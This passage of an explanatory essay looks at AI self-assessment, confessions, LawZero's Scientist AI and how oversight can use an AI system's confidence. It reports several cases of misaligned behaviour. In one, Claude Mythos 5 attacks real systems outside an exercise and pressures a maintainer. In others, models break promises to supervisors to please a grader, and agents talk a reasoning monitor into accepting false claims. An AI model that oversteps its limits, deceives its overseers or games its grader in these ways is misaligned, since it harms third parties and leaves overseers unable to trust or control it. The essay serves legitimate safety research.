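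The objection is related to a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu called "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. An agent that reports what it believes and an agent that reports what the judge will conclude make the same confessions whenever the judge is right. When the judge is wrong, the agent that predicts the judge earns more reward, so training on the judge's verdicts never favors the truthful agent.

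Defenders of confessions reply that judges are hard to predict. A model that isn't sure what the judge will notice takes a risk when it lies, and may do better on average by telling the truth. This argument is plausible for current models and obvious kinds of cheating. It becomes less plausible as models learn more about their judges, and it is weakest for subtle failures, the ones an overseer is most likely to miss without a confession.

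### A predictor that learns from a fixed record

LawZero, where Bengio and several co-authors work, is developing a system called the Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

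The target of its training is a Bayesian posterior. The calculation starts from a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over possible causal models of the world and favours simple ones. Conditioning the prior on a fixed dataset Dₙ of n observations gives the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement and x the context. Nobody can compute this exactly for a realistic world, so Bengio and colleagues propose to train a network Q with a loss that is 0 if Q agrees with Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise. They call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, and not on what its answers might achieve. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

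The dataset also differs from the text a language model learns to continue, which people wrote for their own purposes. The developers would first mark every item as either a fact or a communication act, meaning something that a particular source said at a particular time. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results would count as facts.

Suppose a developer writes, "The leap-year fix works." The dataset would record that this developer wrote this sentence on this date. If half of such fixes work, and developers write the sentence after 90% of working fixes and 60% of faulty ones, the posterior probability that the fix works is

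(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

A system that treated the sentence itself as a fact would report a probability of 1. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. The Predictor would learn from these claims about the people who make them, but would not necessarily change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

If most of the data are communication acts, the Predictor might learn only what people say. Bengio and colleagues therefore require it to estimate the truth of each claim as one possible reason why somebody made the claim. They expect facts to explain the data more compactly than a list of statements could, since a drug's real effect, for example, can account for trial results, journal articles and patients' remarks. This expectation is reasonable, though the support for it will be weakest on subjects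 that people often discuss but seldom measure. The paper sets out what marking the data must achieve but gives no method for doing it. The Predictor also can't start from an existing language model, because such models learned from unmarked text.

### Consequence invariance

An accurate predictor could still influence events to make its own forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants to predict his team's results correctly. He can predict a defeat and then play badly to make the prediction come true.

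Consequence invariance is the rule that nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers, or for what anyone expects to happen. It excludes ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes and less obvious forms of selection. Suppose the billing company trained five Predictors, used all of them for a month and kept the one with the most accurate forecasts. It might then keep one that had made its own forecasts come true. Under the rule, the company must choose by how well each Predictor fits the fixed dataset. It may add the month's results to a larger dataset for a later training run, as ordinary observations.

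The Predictor can still answer questions about its own influence. For the earlier agent, which succeeded with probability 0.4 + 0.4r if it reported r, the Predictor would be asked questions such as "If the reported probability were 0.5, what would the chance of success be?" The correct answer is 0.6, and training would reward that answer whatever the company later did with it. A program outside the Predictor, called the scaffold, then searches for a number that stays accurate after people read it, and finds 2/3. The counterfactual oracle's answers lacked this property.

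When several forecasts remain accurate, as in the bank run, the scaffold must choose among them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as picking the forecast with the least expected harm. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that making sure the Predictor answers such hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They require training to treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike, for every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. In one of their examples, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. It moves right with exactly the probability the Predictor announces, as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4, so the Predictor could influence where the marker goes without ever being inaccurate.

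Swapping left and right is a valid relabelling here, so an invariant Predictor that announces 0.6 for a step to the right at position 3 must announce 0.4 at position −3. The condition therefore prevents the Predictor from driving the marker to position 5, which would require announcing more than 0.5 at both positions. The Predictor can still drive the marker back to 0, because that policy stays the same when left and right are swapped. The condition protects only as far as the situation is symmetric, and a real company's future has few symmetries that anyone could write down. Bengio and colleagues say that the formal condition is difficult to check from a Predictor's behaviour, and that how exactly it relates to the informal rule needs further study.

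### What the safety theorem assumes

No trained Predictor will match the posterior perfectly, and its errors might combine to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues prove a theorem about how likely training is to produce a Predictor with such harmful errors. The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and add a guardrail that withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's estimate, would make the event much more likely. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the event, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. These probabilities come from the posterior, so the definition covers only dangers that can be foreseen from the data.

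Now divide all possible Predictors into bands with nearly the same loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the bound is 1, which holds for any probability. The proof is short, because the dangerous share in every band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that C and R are small.

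R is expected to be small because the harms in question require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They offer this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But because a network judges all 10,000 messages with the same weights, a single flaw, such as a tendency to treat flattery as harmless, could produce all the mistakes. The share might then be nearer to one in 100. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that dangerous Predictors would be less rare if harmful errors lay in directions in which the network can vary widely without changing its loss.

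Consequence invariance is the main reason to expect a small C, although the proof doesn't use it. If nothing in the training signal distinguishes dangerous Predictors, training can't directly select for them. It could still favour them by accident, if a feature that reduces the loss also tends to bring dangerous errors. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove the claim.

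The theorem alone wouldn't be enough for a company to conclude that its system was safe. The exact posterior would also have to be safe behind the guardrail, and checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this, because many small risks can add up to a large one. The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data. It doesn't cover misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or honest errors due to too little data or computing power. Those errors are the billing company's main concern, so the theorem would be little help in deciding whether to trust a 0.7 on the leap-year fix. The paper contains no experiments, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the system as work in progress.

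The theorem also applies only to the Predictor, and the scaffold can turn a system without goals into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a scaffold may call on an untrusted model that has goals. Suppose the company's scaffold gets 50 changes from an ordinary coding model, uses the Predictor to estimate how each would affect next quarter's revenue, and merges the one with the highest estimate. The system as a whole pursues revenue, even though nobody trained the Predictor to do so, and it may select a change that quietly overcharges customers. The advantage over an ordinary agent is that an auditor can read the goal in the scaffold's code.

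### One network or two

The same network writes an answer and the confession about it. While confessing, it can use attention to read the activations from its original work, including any reasoning it never put into words. An outside estimator has only the eleven lines and the test results, so it may not be able to tell deliberate tampering from careless editing.

Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much this access improves confessions. They suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's. The benefit may be small for judging correctness, as the probes of Ashuach and colleagues suggested. Confessions seemed to get worse only on the sandbagging test, where the missing information was the motive. This is unexpected, because motives leave fewer traces in the text, so access should help more with them.

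The same network writes the code and the confession, so a mistaken belief such as the agent's false leap-year rule will affect both. Motives might carry over too. If training on merged changes has taught the network to present its work favourably, it could do the same in its confessions, even though they have a separate reward.

The influence through shared parameters can also run in the other direction, because training a model to confess changes the weights it uses to write code. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a design between the two extremes. Its honest reporter is an adapter, a small set of additional weights that stays off while the model produces its main answer. Training the adapter therefore can't change the answer. But the adapter works together with the main network's weights, so further training of the main network may still change the reports.

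The Predictor has its own weights, which are never trained on the agent's rewards. This makes it independent of the agent's motives but only partly independent of the agent's errors, because two models that learn from much the same books and websites may learn the same false belief.

A separate network could also contain beliefs that it doesn't report. To make this less likely, Bengio and colleagues add a component called the Explainer, which generates plain-language statements of the considerations behind an estimate. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and uses them in its answer. Bengio and colleagues concede that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because some of what a network represents may not be expressible in words.

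### Models that side with their grader

Both designs depend on training a reporter to be accurate without teaching it to tailor its reports to whatever scores them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. They call this dependence reward-seeking. It is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour because a model trying to satisfy its grader and one trying to do what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

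The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt wouldn't have been reliable, since a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy learned the opposite. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so that the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The final documents gave the two parties opposing wishes because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models had inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

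The main subjects were versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
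|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly chose the style the grader preferred over those preferred by users or OpenAI's leadership or required by an invented EU law. Their preferences among the other three changed much less.

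Højmark and colleagues applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards that led them to cheat on coding tests. For one stylistic choice, this training had raised the average effect of the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The researchers checked several other explanations for the coding-style results, including that later versions absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the increase.

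Højmark and colleagues did not test confessions, but their findings are partly encouraging for them. The confession judge is a grader that rewards honesty, and the late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that its grader wanted honesty. A reward-seeking model should therefore confess if it expects the judge to recognise the truth. But it would keep quiet about the subtle tampering in the billing example, where silence earned 0.99 and confession 0.95, and it would have no reason to confess if it believed that nobody was scoring its report. High accuracy during training can't rule out a reward-seeking model. Developers could look for one by changing what a model believes the confession judge rewards and seeing whether its confessions change.

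For the Predictor, the study supports the diagnosis more than the proposed cure. OpenAI didn't set out to teach o3 to side with its grader. The tendency grew while the model was being rewarded for results, probably because attending to the grader raises reward in many different tasks. Consequence invariance forbids rewarding results, but the Predictor is still trained to minimise a loss. If it learned to pursue a low loss for its own sake, it would answer like an honest Predictor on every kind of question that its training covered well. It could answer differently on questions about harm that training covered thinly, and the guardrail relies on those answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give such questions a minimum weight.

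Once a Predictor exists, researchers could test it in the same way. They could add documents to one copy's data in which people claim that the scoring program gives better scores to low estimates of harm, and add documents claiming the opposite to another copy's data. The dataset should record both claims as things that people said, and the two copies should give nearly the same estimates of how likely a chemical recipe is to injure someone. If each copy's estimates moved towards those that supposedly score better, the Predictor would be seeking reward despite its training.

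## What self-assessment adds to oversight and what it misses

Even an imperfect self-assessment is useful if it helps a reviewer find more of an agent's errors than they would by chance. The billing company could use its own records to calculate how many more errors the reviewer would find and how many would still get through.

### Reviewing 100 tasks out of 1,000

Suppose the agent completes 1,000 tasks and gets 100 of them wrong. The reviewer has time to check 100 tasks and catches every error in them. If the reviewer picks tasks at random, they find about 10 errors, and about 10% of the other 900 tasks are still wrong. But if 40 of the errors are among the 100 tasks where the agent reported the least confidence, the reviewer can find all 40 by checking those tasks. That leaves 60 errors in the other 900, or 6.7%.

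The earlier amounts (10 for a correct merge, 40 lost on a faulty one, 4 for a review) put a value on the difference.

| Tasks the reviewer checks | Errors found | Errors merged | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 5,000 |
| The 100 least confident | 40 | 60 | 6,200 |
| Exactly the 100 wrong ones | 100 | 0 | 8,600 |

Reviewing tasks at random only breaks even, because each review costs 4 and has a 10% chance of preventing a loss of 40. Using the agent's confidence to choose which tasks to review adds 1,200, a third of what a perfect ranking would add. Unless the company can sort the other 900 tasks further, it should stop there, because each further review would cost 4 and save an average of 2.7. It would knowingly merge 60 errors, all in work the agent was fairly sure about.

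The example is realistic for current models. If the agent's confidence only divided the tasks into these two groups, its AUROC would be about 0.67, a typical score in the experiments described earlier.

Researchers generalise this calculation with two quantities. Coverage is the share of tasks that go through without review, or of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining. Risk is the error rate among them. In the example, risk is 10% at a coverage of 1 and 6.7% at a coverage of 0.9. The risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as coverage falls, with the least confident tasks removed first. Removing tasks at random keeps risk at 10%, while a perfect ranking reduces it to 0 at a coverage of 0.9. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. The area is 0.100 for random removal, about 0.068 for the agent and 0.005 for a perfect ranking. Only the order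 of the confidences matters, so overstating all of them by the same amount doesn't change the curve.

### Results on abstention

A model that abstains more will usually make fewer errors, even if it chooses badly when to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives false answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. But the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about. A fair comparison therefore has to be made at the same coverage, which is the share of questions a model answers.

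At coverage c, they show that the risk is

r(c) = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

Here r₀ is the error rate before any answers are withheld. A is the number of answers the method corrects, minus the number it turns from right to wrong, as a share of the answers given. D is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. In the review example, nobody improves the agent's work, so A = 0, and the agent gets 40 of the 100 withheld tasks wrong, so D = 0.4. With c = 0.9, this gives 0.111 − 0.044 = 0.067, as before.

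Zhang and colleagues used the formula to examine TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers with +1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. TruthRL had lower risk than an outside threshold applied to the same model before training. Part of that advantage came from the weak confidence estimate used by one of the thresholds. D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 59.5% for a threshold on token probabilities, but a threshold on semantic entropy reached 84.6%. The rest came from A, which averaged about 5 percentage points, so the training had mainly taught the models to answer better.

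The researchers then trained the models for accuracy alone and added a threshold on a probe afterwards. Across three open models and three sets of factual questions, the average risk at the same coverage was 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other methods. The method beat TruthRL only narrowly, in 17 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but a probe fitted after the training largely made up for this. The billing company should therefore refit its probe whenever its supplier trains the agent further.

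Zong and colleagues counted the errors abstention catches and the right answers it keeps. They let a model abstain, then made it guess anyway to see whether it would have been right. GPT-5 mini, told to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, caught 88% of its errors on little-known facts but kept only 47% of its right answers. Llama 3 8B gave almost no answers under the same instruction. When the researchers instead ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and released the top 56%, they caught 66% of the errors and kept 82% of the right answers. In the review example, the company catches 40% of the errors and keeps 93% of the right answers.

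The researchers' own prompt included principles and payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. These payoffs imply a confidence threshold of 0.7 for answering. At the same coverage, the prompt did slightly worse than the ranking for GPT-5 mini, but better for Llama and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### Signals during the work

An uncertainty score reported with the finished change can affect only how that change is handled. If the agent flagged its doubt about the calendar rule before writing the eleven lines, the harness could look up the rule first.

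Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained two versions of a model to express uncertainty. One stated its confidence after answering. The other wrote a special marker into its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact, and a small probe then determined whether to fetch documents.

Training the final confidence cut its calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Errors with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% of all errors to 3.9%. These results are better than the reward would suggest. The reward equaled the model's stated confidence if the answer was right and minus that amount if it was wrong. For an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, the average reward is 0.2 times the stated confidence, so the model does best by claiming certainty. Low confidence gives a better average reward only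 when an answer is more likely wrong than right. Most of this model's answers were wrong, so the reward mostly pushed its confidence in a useful direction, but it might make a model that is usually right overconfident.

The marker exposed many errors that the model had previously made without warning, so it suits an overseer who wants to miss as few errors as possible. Final confidence was better overall for deciding when to fetch documents, and it led to fewer unnecessary searches.

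The marker also interferes more with the work, because it stays in the model's text. Guo and colleagues found that training the marker changed the network's later layers considerably, while training the final confidence mostly refined how the network turned an existing signal into a number. An earlier warning may therefore leave the estimate less separate from the reasoning.

### How often deployed agents ask

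Field data on this are scarce, and most come from companies that sell agents. Darwin AI, a software vendor, summarises Anthropic's study of its own coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), to gather diagnostic information (21%) or to clarify a vague request (13%). People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions) or because it seemed stuck or slow (17%).

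Cursor's coding tool has a mode in which a separate classifier reviews the agent's actions. The user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked, but the two figures are hard to compare because one counts chats and the other counts actions. When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often continue in a safer way without involving anyone. These interruptions depend on the classifier's judgement, so they are weak evidence of the agent's own confidence.

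Counting stops doesn't show whether an agent stopped at the right moments. If one agent asks about 100 tasks at random and another asks about its 100 least certain tasks, both ask about 10% of their tasks, but in the review example the first brings up 10 errors and the second 40. To tell them apart, a company would have to check a sample of the work each agent did not ask about.

### True, effective and permitted

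In Anthropic's data, 48% of the stops were to choose an approach or clarify a request, which both concern what the user wanted. An agent can stop for either reason without any doubt about facts or technique. It may know that two fixes would both work and still need to ask which one the company prefers.

A single confidence figure can hide this, because an action can be "right" in at least three senses. The agent's belief behind it may be true, such as that invoices fail on 29 February. The action may have the intended effect. And the people responsible for the system may allow or want it. Suppose the billing agent finds an administrator's password in an old file, which would let it merge its own fix without review. It could be 99% sure that the password is valid and 98% sure that the merge would succeed, and be right about both, but neither figure measures whether it is allowed to use the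 password.

Suppose 15 of the 100 errors in the review example are changes that work but nobody wanted, and the agent's confidence reflects only whether a change works. Those 15 will fall among the 100 least confident tasks at about the same rate as correct changes (60 in 900), so the reviewer will find about one of the 15.

The company could also ask the AI for the probability that a reviewer would approve the action, and test these estimates against past verdicts. That would help direct the reviewer's attention. But permission is partly a decision that someone with authority can make either way, so a 0.9 probability of approval doesn't give the AI permission to act.

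### Attacks on real targets

Two investigations in 2026 show how much the answers to these questions can differ. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to attack a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

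In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run with simulated tools. They restarted the model just before the attack, from a summary of its work, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue in some runs and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise in others.

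With about four additions, the model's most common answer was that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it went on attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 additions, so the evidence about the target changed its answers but not its behaviour. Also adding a section that explicitly forbade the attack usually stopped it, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

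By asking the direct question, an overseer could have learned something that the model's actions did not reveal. But the question would probably have missed the attack in the original run, because without the additions the model more often than not failed to call it harmful and out of scope. Wording also mattered. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked after stating, in a separate run, that doing so would cause harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

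In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to carry the attack through in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and six other models in 8% or fewer. The low figures are hard to interpret because newer Anthropic models often suspected that their conduct was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. When Mythos 5 did not go ahead, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas several other models mainly wrote that an attack was harmful or outside the task. Whether an attack would work seems to have influenced Mythos 5 more than whether it was allowed, so a report of high confidence in success would have been a warning sign.

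The second investigation is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that they were simulated. Anthropic showed each tool result from that run to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps.

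The estimate also depended on when and how the model was asked. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. About 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility shortly after it had committed to the attack, but only about 15% did some 180 actions later. The model also acknowledged possible harm twice as often (27% against 13%) when the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read. An overseer would do better to ask before the agent has done much work on a plan, or to ask a fresh copy of the model to assess the evidence.

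In one exchange, the model estimated a 5% probability that its target was real. This was much too low, but it should still have been enough to make the model stop. Under the threshold rule, a 5% risk is worth taking only if the harm from a mistake is at most 19 times the benefit of success, and the harm from a real attack would exceed 19 times the benefit of solving an exercise. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%. In cases of this kind, it withdrew its admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time. A program outside the model could have acted on the 5% estimate before the model revised it.

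Hints that the target was real hardly changed the model's actions in either investigation. Unlike AISI, Anthropic found that a plain statement that the target was real, placed in the latest tool result, always kept the model from continuing the attack by its original route, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The difference may be partly because AISI put its information into a summary of earlier work. In Anthropic's test, a reminder of the permitted scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, and 40% if it came three steps earlier.

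The opposite happened in another of the four incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly thought it had permission to attack. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the fictional target had the same name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

All this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, where the assigned task is to attack something and parts of the setting really are simulated. An agent working on billing software would have less reason to think that an attack was allowed or that the setting was simulated. Still, Mythos 5's actions matched its answers less closely than abstention matches confidence in trivia experiments, and the stakes were higher.

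### Safety and capability

Better self-assessment could improve safety by catching errors that people cannot easily find themselves. A system that detected the weak steps in its own arguments would produce less work that is plausible but wrong, which would matter most in fields where few people can check the results, including AI safety research. Such a system might also agree less often with mistaken users. If it checked its plans against the answer it would give to a direct question, it could avoid actions like those of Mythos 5.

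The counterargument is that the same skill makes a system more capable. An agent that knows which of its attempts failed can retry only those, much as the harness around Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

The billing company could also use the better confidence estimates to work faster instead of reducing errors. If the 40 errors are spread evenly over the 100 tasks the agent is least confident about, 25 of those tasks contain about 10 errors, as many as the reviewer would find in 100 random tasks. The company could therefore cut its reviews by three quarters and keep its old error rate. Or it could keep reviewing 100 tasks but give the agent 4,000 instead of 1,000, which would produce more software but merge 360 errors instead of 90.

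The reply is strongest for estimates of whether an action will work. An agent that often gives up an attack because of practical obstacles would waste fewer attempts if it could judge those obstacles better, and would succeed more often when it went ahead. Better judgement about what is permitted carries less of this risk. But Mythos 5 could often make that judgement when asked and went ahead regardless, so the safety benefit is clearer when the judgement reaches someone who can stop the agent than when only the agent has it.

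### Reading the reasoning

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives an overseer much more information than a number. If the billing agent reports 0.7, its reasoning may show that it is unsure about years like 2100. If it writes that it will rewrite the failing test, a monitor can catch that plan, which a confidence figure would not reveal.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that people often confuse several properties of a reasoning trace. A trace is visible if the overseer can see it. Suppliers may release only a summary, which can leave out the hesitation that a monitor would need. A trace is faithful if its content reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if a particular monitor can use it to detect some behaviour in new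 cases more accurately than a simple baseline can.

Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful, and the reverse is also possible. The billing agent may decide to rewrite the test for one reason and write down another, but a monitor will still see that it plans to rewrite the test. The agent may also faithfully state its false leap-year rule, but a monitor that believes the same rule won't notice the error.

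Li and colleagues use two case studies to argue that evidence for one of these properties does not establish the other. In one study, three open models analysed code for security flaws. The researchers removed a direction in one model's activations that tracked whether it had identified a flaw. This changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. That is modest evidence that the reasoning step affected the answer, but it does not prove that the written reasoning was faithful. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses using the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For the smallest open model, the jury agreed with the human grade 42% of the time, and would have agreed 53% of the time by always answering "correct". Across all three open models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. It unanimously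 accepted one convincing account of a memory error that could not occur.

In the other study, a suggestion from a supposed authority sometimes changed a model's answer. On this small set of cases, a monitor could tell the changed answers from the unchanged ones, but a rule that used only the final answer could too, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. Seven methods of analysis found no compact mechanism for the effect inside the network, and whether the reasoning was faithful remained unknown.

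A trace can even make a monitor worse. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the most serious incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's arguments that the targets were simulated. It caught the other incidents. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic had switched off for the tests would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth. Järviniemi and colleagues found that every clearly invalid argument they identified about the maintainer favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They also found many attacks with nothing in the reasoning to alert a reader. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

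The same researchers describe access to the reasoning as crucial to understanding the incident, so hiding it from everyone would be a poor remedy. A company can instead run its monitor twice on past changes with known faults, once with the agent's reasoning and once with only its actions and their results. Cases where the monitor raises an alarm only when it can't see the reasoning are worth a reviewer's time, however confident the agent was.

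## Who should apply the threshold

Once the billing company has chosen a threshold of 0.9, someone or something has to apply it to each change. The agent could do this itself and hand over only the changes it doubts. A program such as the release system could do it, or a person could decide case by case. The choice affects what information the decision uses, whose mistakes distort it and who can change the rule.

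### The argument for a separate judge

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that the agent must not be the one to decide. Sawaf calls governance "reflexive" when the same party governs and is governed, and rejects it on four grounds:

1. Governing is like refereeing or auditing. The authority to judge has to come from outside the party under judgment, and a football team that referees its own match has no referee.
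2. A system that evaluates its own outputs cannot verify that the evaluation is sound. If the system drifts or an attacker compromises it, the evaluation goes wrong with it.
3. Even a flawless internal check would lack legitimacy, because nobody could independently verify its results.
4. Governance must hold against every kind of threat, from a harmful answer to one user to an AI system that acts without anyone's permission. Existing arrangements all depend on the provider's cooperation, which becomes less reliable as the threats become more serious.

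Sawaf concludes that judgment must sit outside the AI system but stay connected to it while it runs. Sawaf proposes a layer between the system and its users that receives every input and output before it takes effect. Someone other than the operator would build and host this layer, public authorities would write its rules, and outsiders could inspect its decisions.

The comparison with refereeing concerns what should be called "governance", not how many faults will reach the company's live code. If the agent catches 30 faults by rerunning its tests, the company is better off whether or not that counts as governance. In Sawaf's precedents, such as independent auditing and drug regulation, the party being checked gains from a favourable verdict. An agent resembles that party if its training rewarded merged changes, but the resemblance is less clear otherwise.

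Sawaf also treats the model and the company behind it as one party, though they can be separated. The release system is outside the agent, so the agent can't move the threshold, but the system belongs to a company that profits from merging quickly. With G = 4 and L = 36, the company's threshold is 0.9. If each faulty merge also caused customers a loss of 360, counting their losses would raise L to 396 and the threshold to 0.99. A program can therefore protect the decision from the agent's habits and still leave out the customers, who bear most of the harm. This is a good reason for outsiders to have a say in the rule, even if the company's software applies it.

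The claim about self-evaluation matters most for confidence estimates. Sawaf accepts that a self-check could work if it failed independently of the system, but considers the failures "correlated by construction". They are correlated, but the degree of correlation matters. Suppose 100 of the agent's changes are faulty. An outside check that misses a random 10% of faults lets 10 through. Gemma approved 68% of its own wrong trivia answers, and a self-check that weak would let 68 through. If the outside check is a second model with the same errors that caused 40 of the faults, it misses those 40 and 10% of the other 60, so it lets 46 through. Using a different network for the check helps only to the extent that the two networks make different mistakes.

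A judge can also be somewhat independent of the model it judges even if the two share the same weights. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incident, fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised signs that the systems were real far more often than the original did during the attack. The copies had the same weights but not the long transcript in which the original had persuaded itself to carry out the attack.

As for legitimacy, independent verification doesn't require an outside decision in every case. Just as accountants examine a sample of a firm's transactions, outsiders could examine a sample of the changes an agent approved for itself. Sawaf replies that AI systems act too fast for occasional checks. That is convincing when an agent can delete a database, but less so when its mistake is a wrong invoice that the company can correct the next day.

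Sawaf's own proposal would also fall short of the demand that governance hold against every threat. It excludes models that run locally or in isolated environments. It also needs the operator's cooperation, since someone must make the operator send all traffic through the layer. Sawaf leaves the technical design to a later paper. No arrangement a company can choose will stop every threat, so it is more useful to ask which faults each one misses.

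The argument therefore supports outside control over the rule and outside checks on how well it works, but it doesn't show that an agent should never judge its own work.

### What an outside judge can know

An outside judge may still depend on information from the party it judges. Drug regulators make their own decisions, but they base them largely on trials that the manufacturers ran. The release system likewise bases its decision on the agent's number. If the agent's false leap-year rule leads it to report 0.95, the release system will merge the faulty change, just as the agent would have.

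Ignoring the number would remove this dependence, but the reviewer in the review example would then find 10 errors instead of 40. Combining the number with evidence that goes wrong for different reasons is better.

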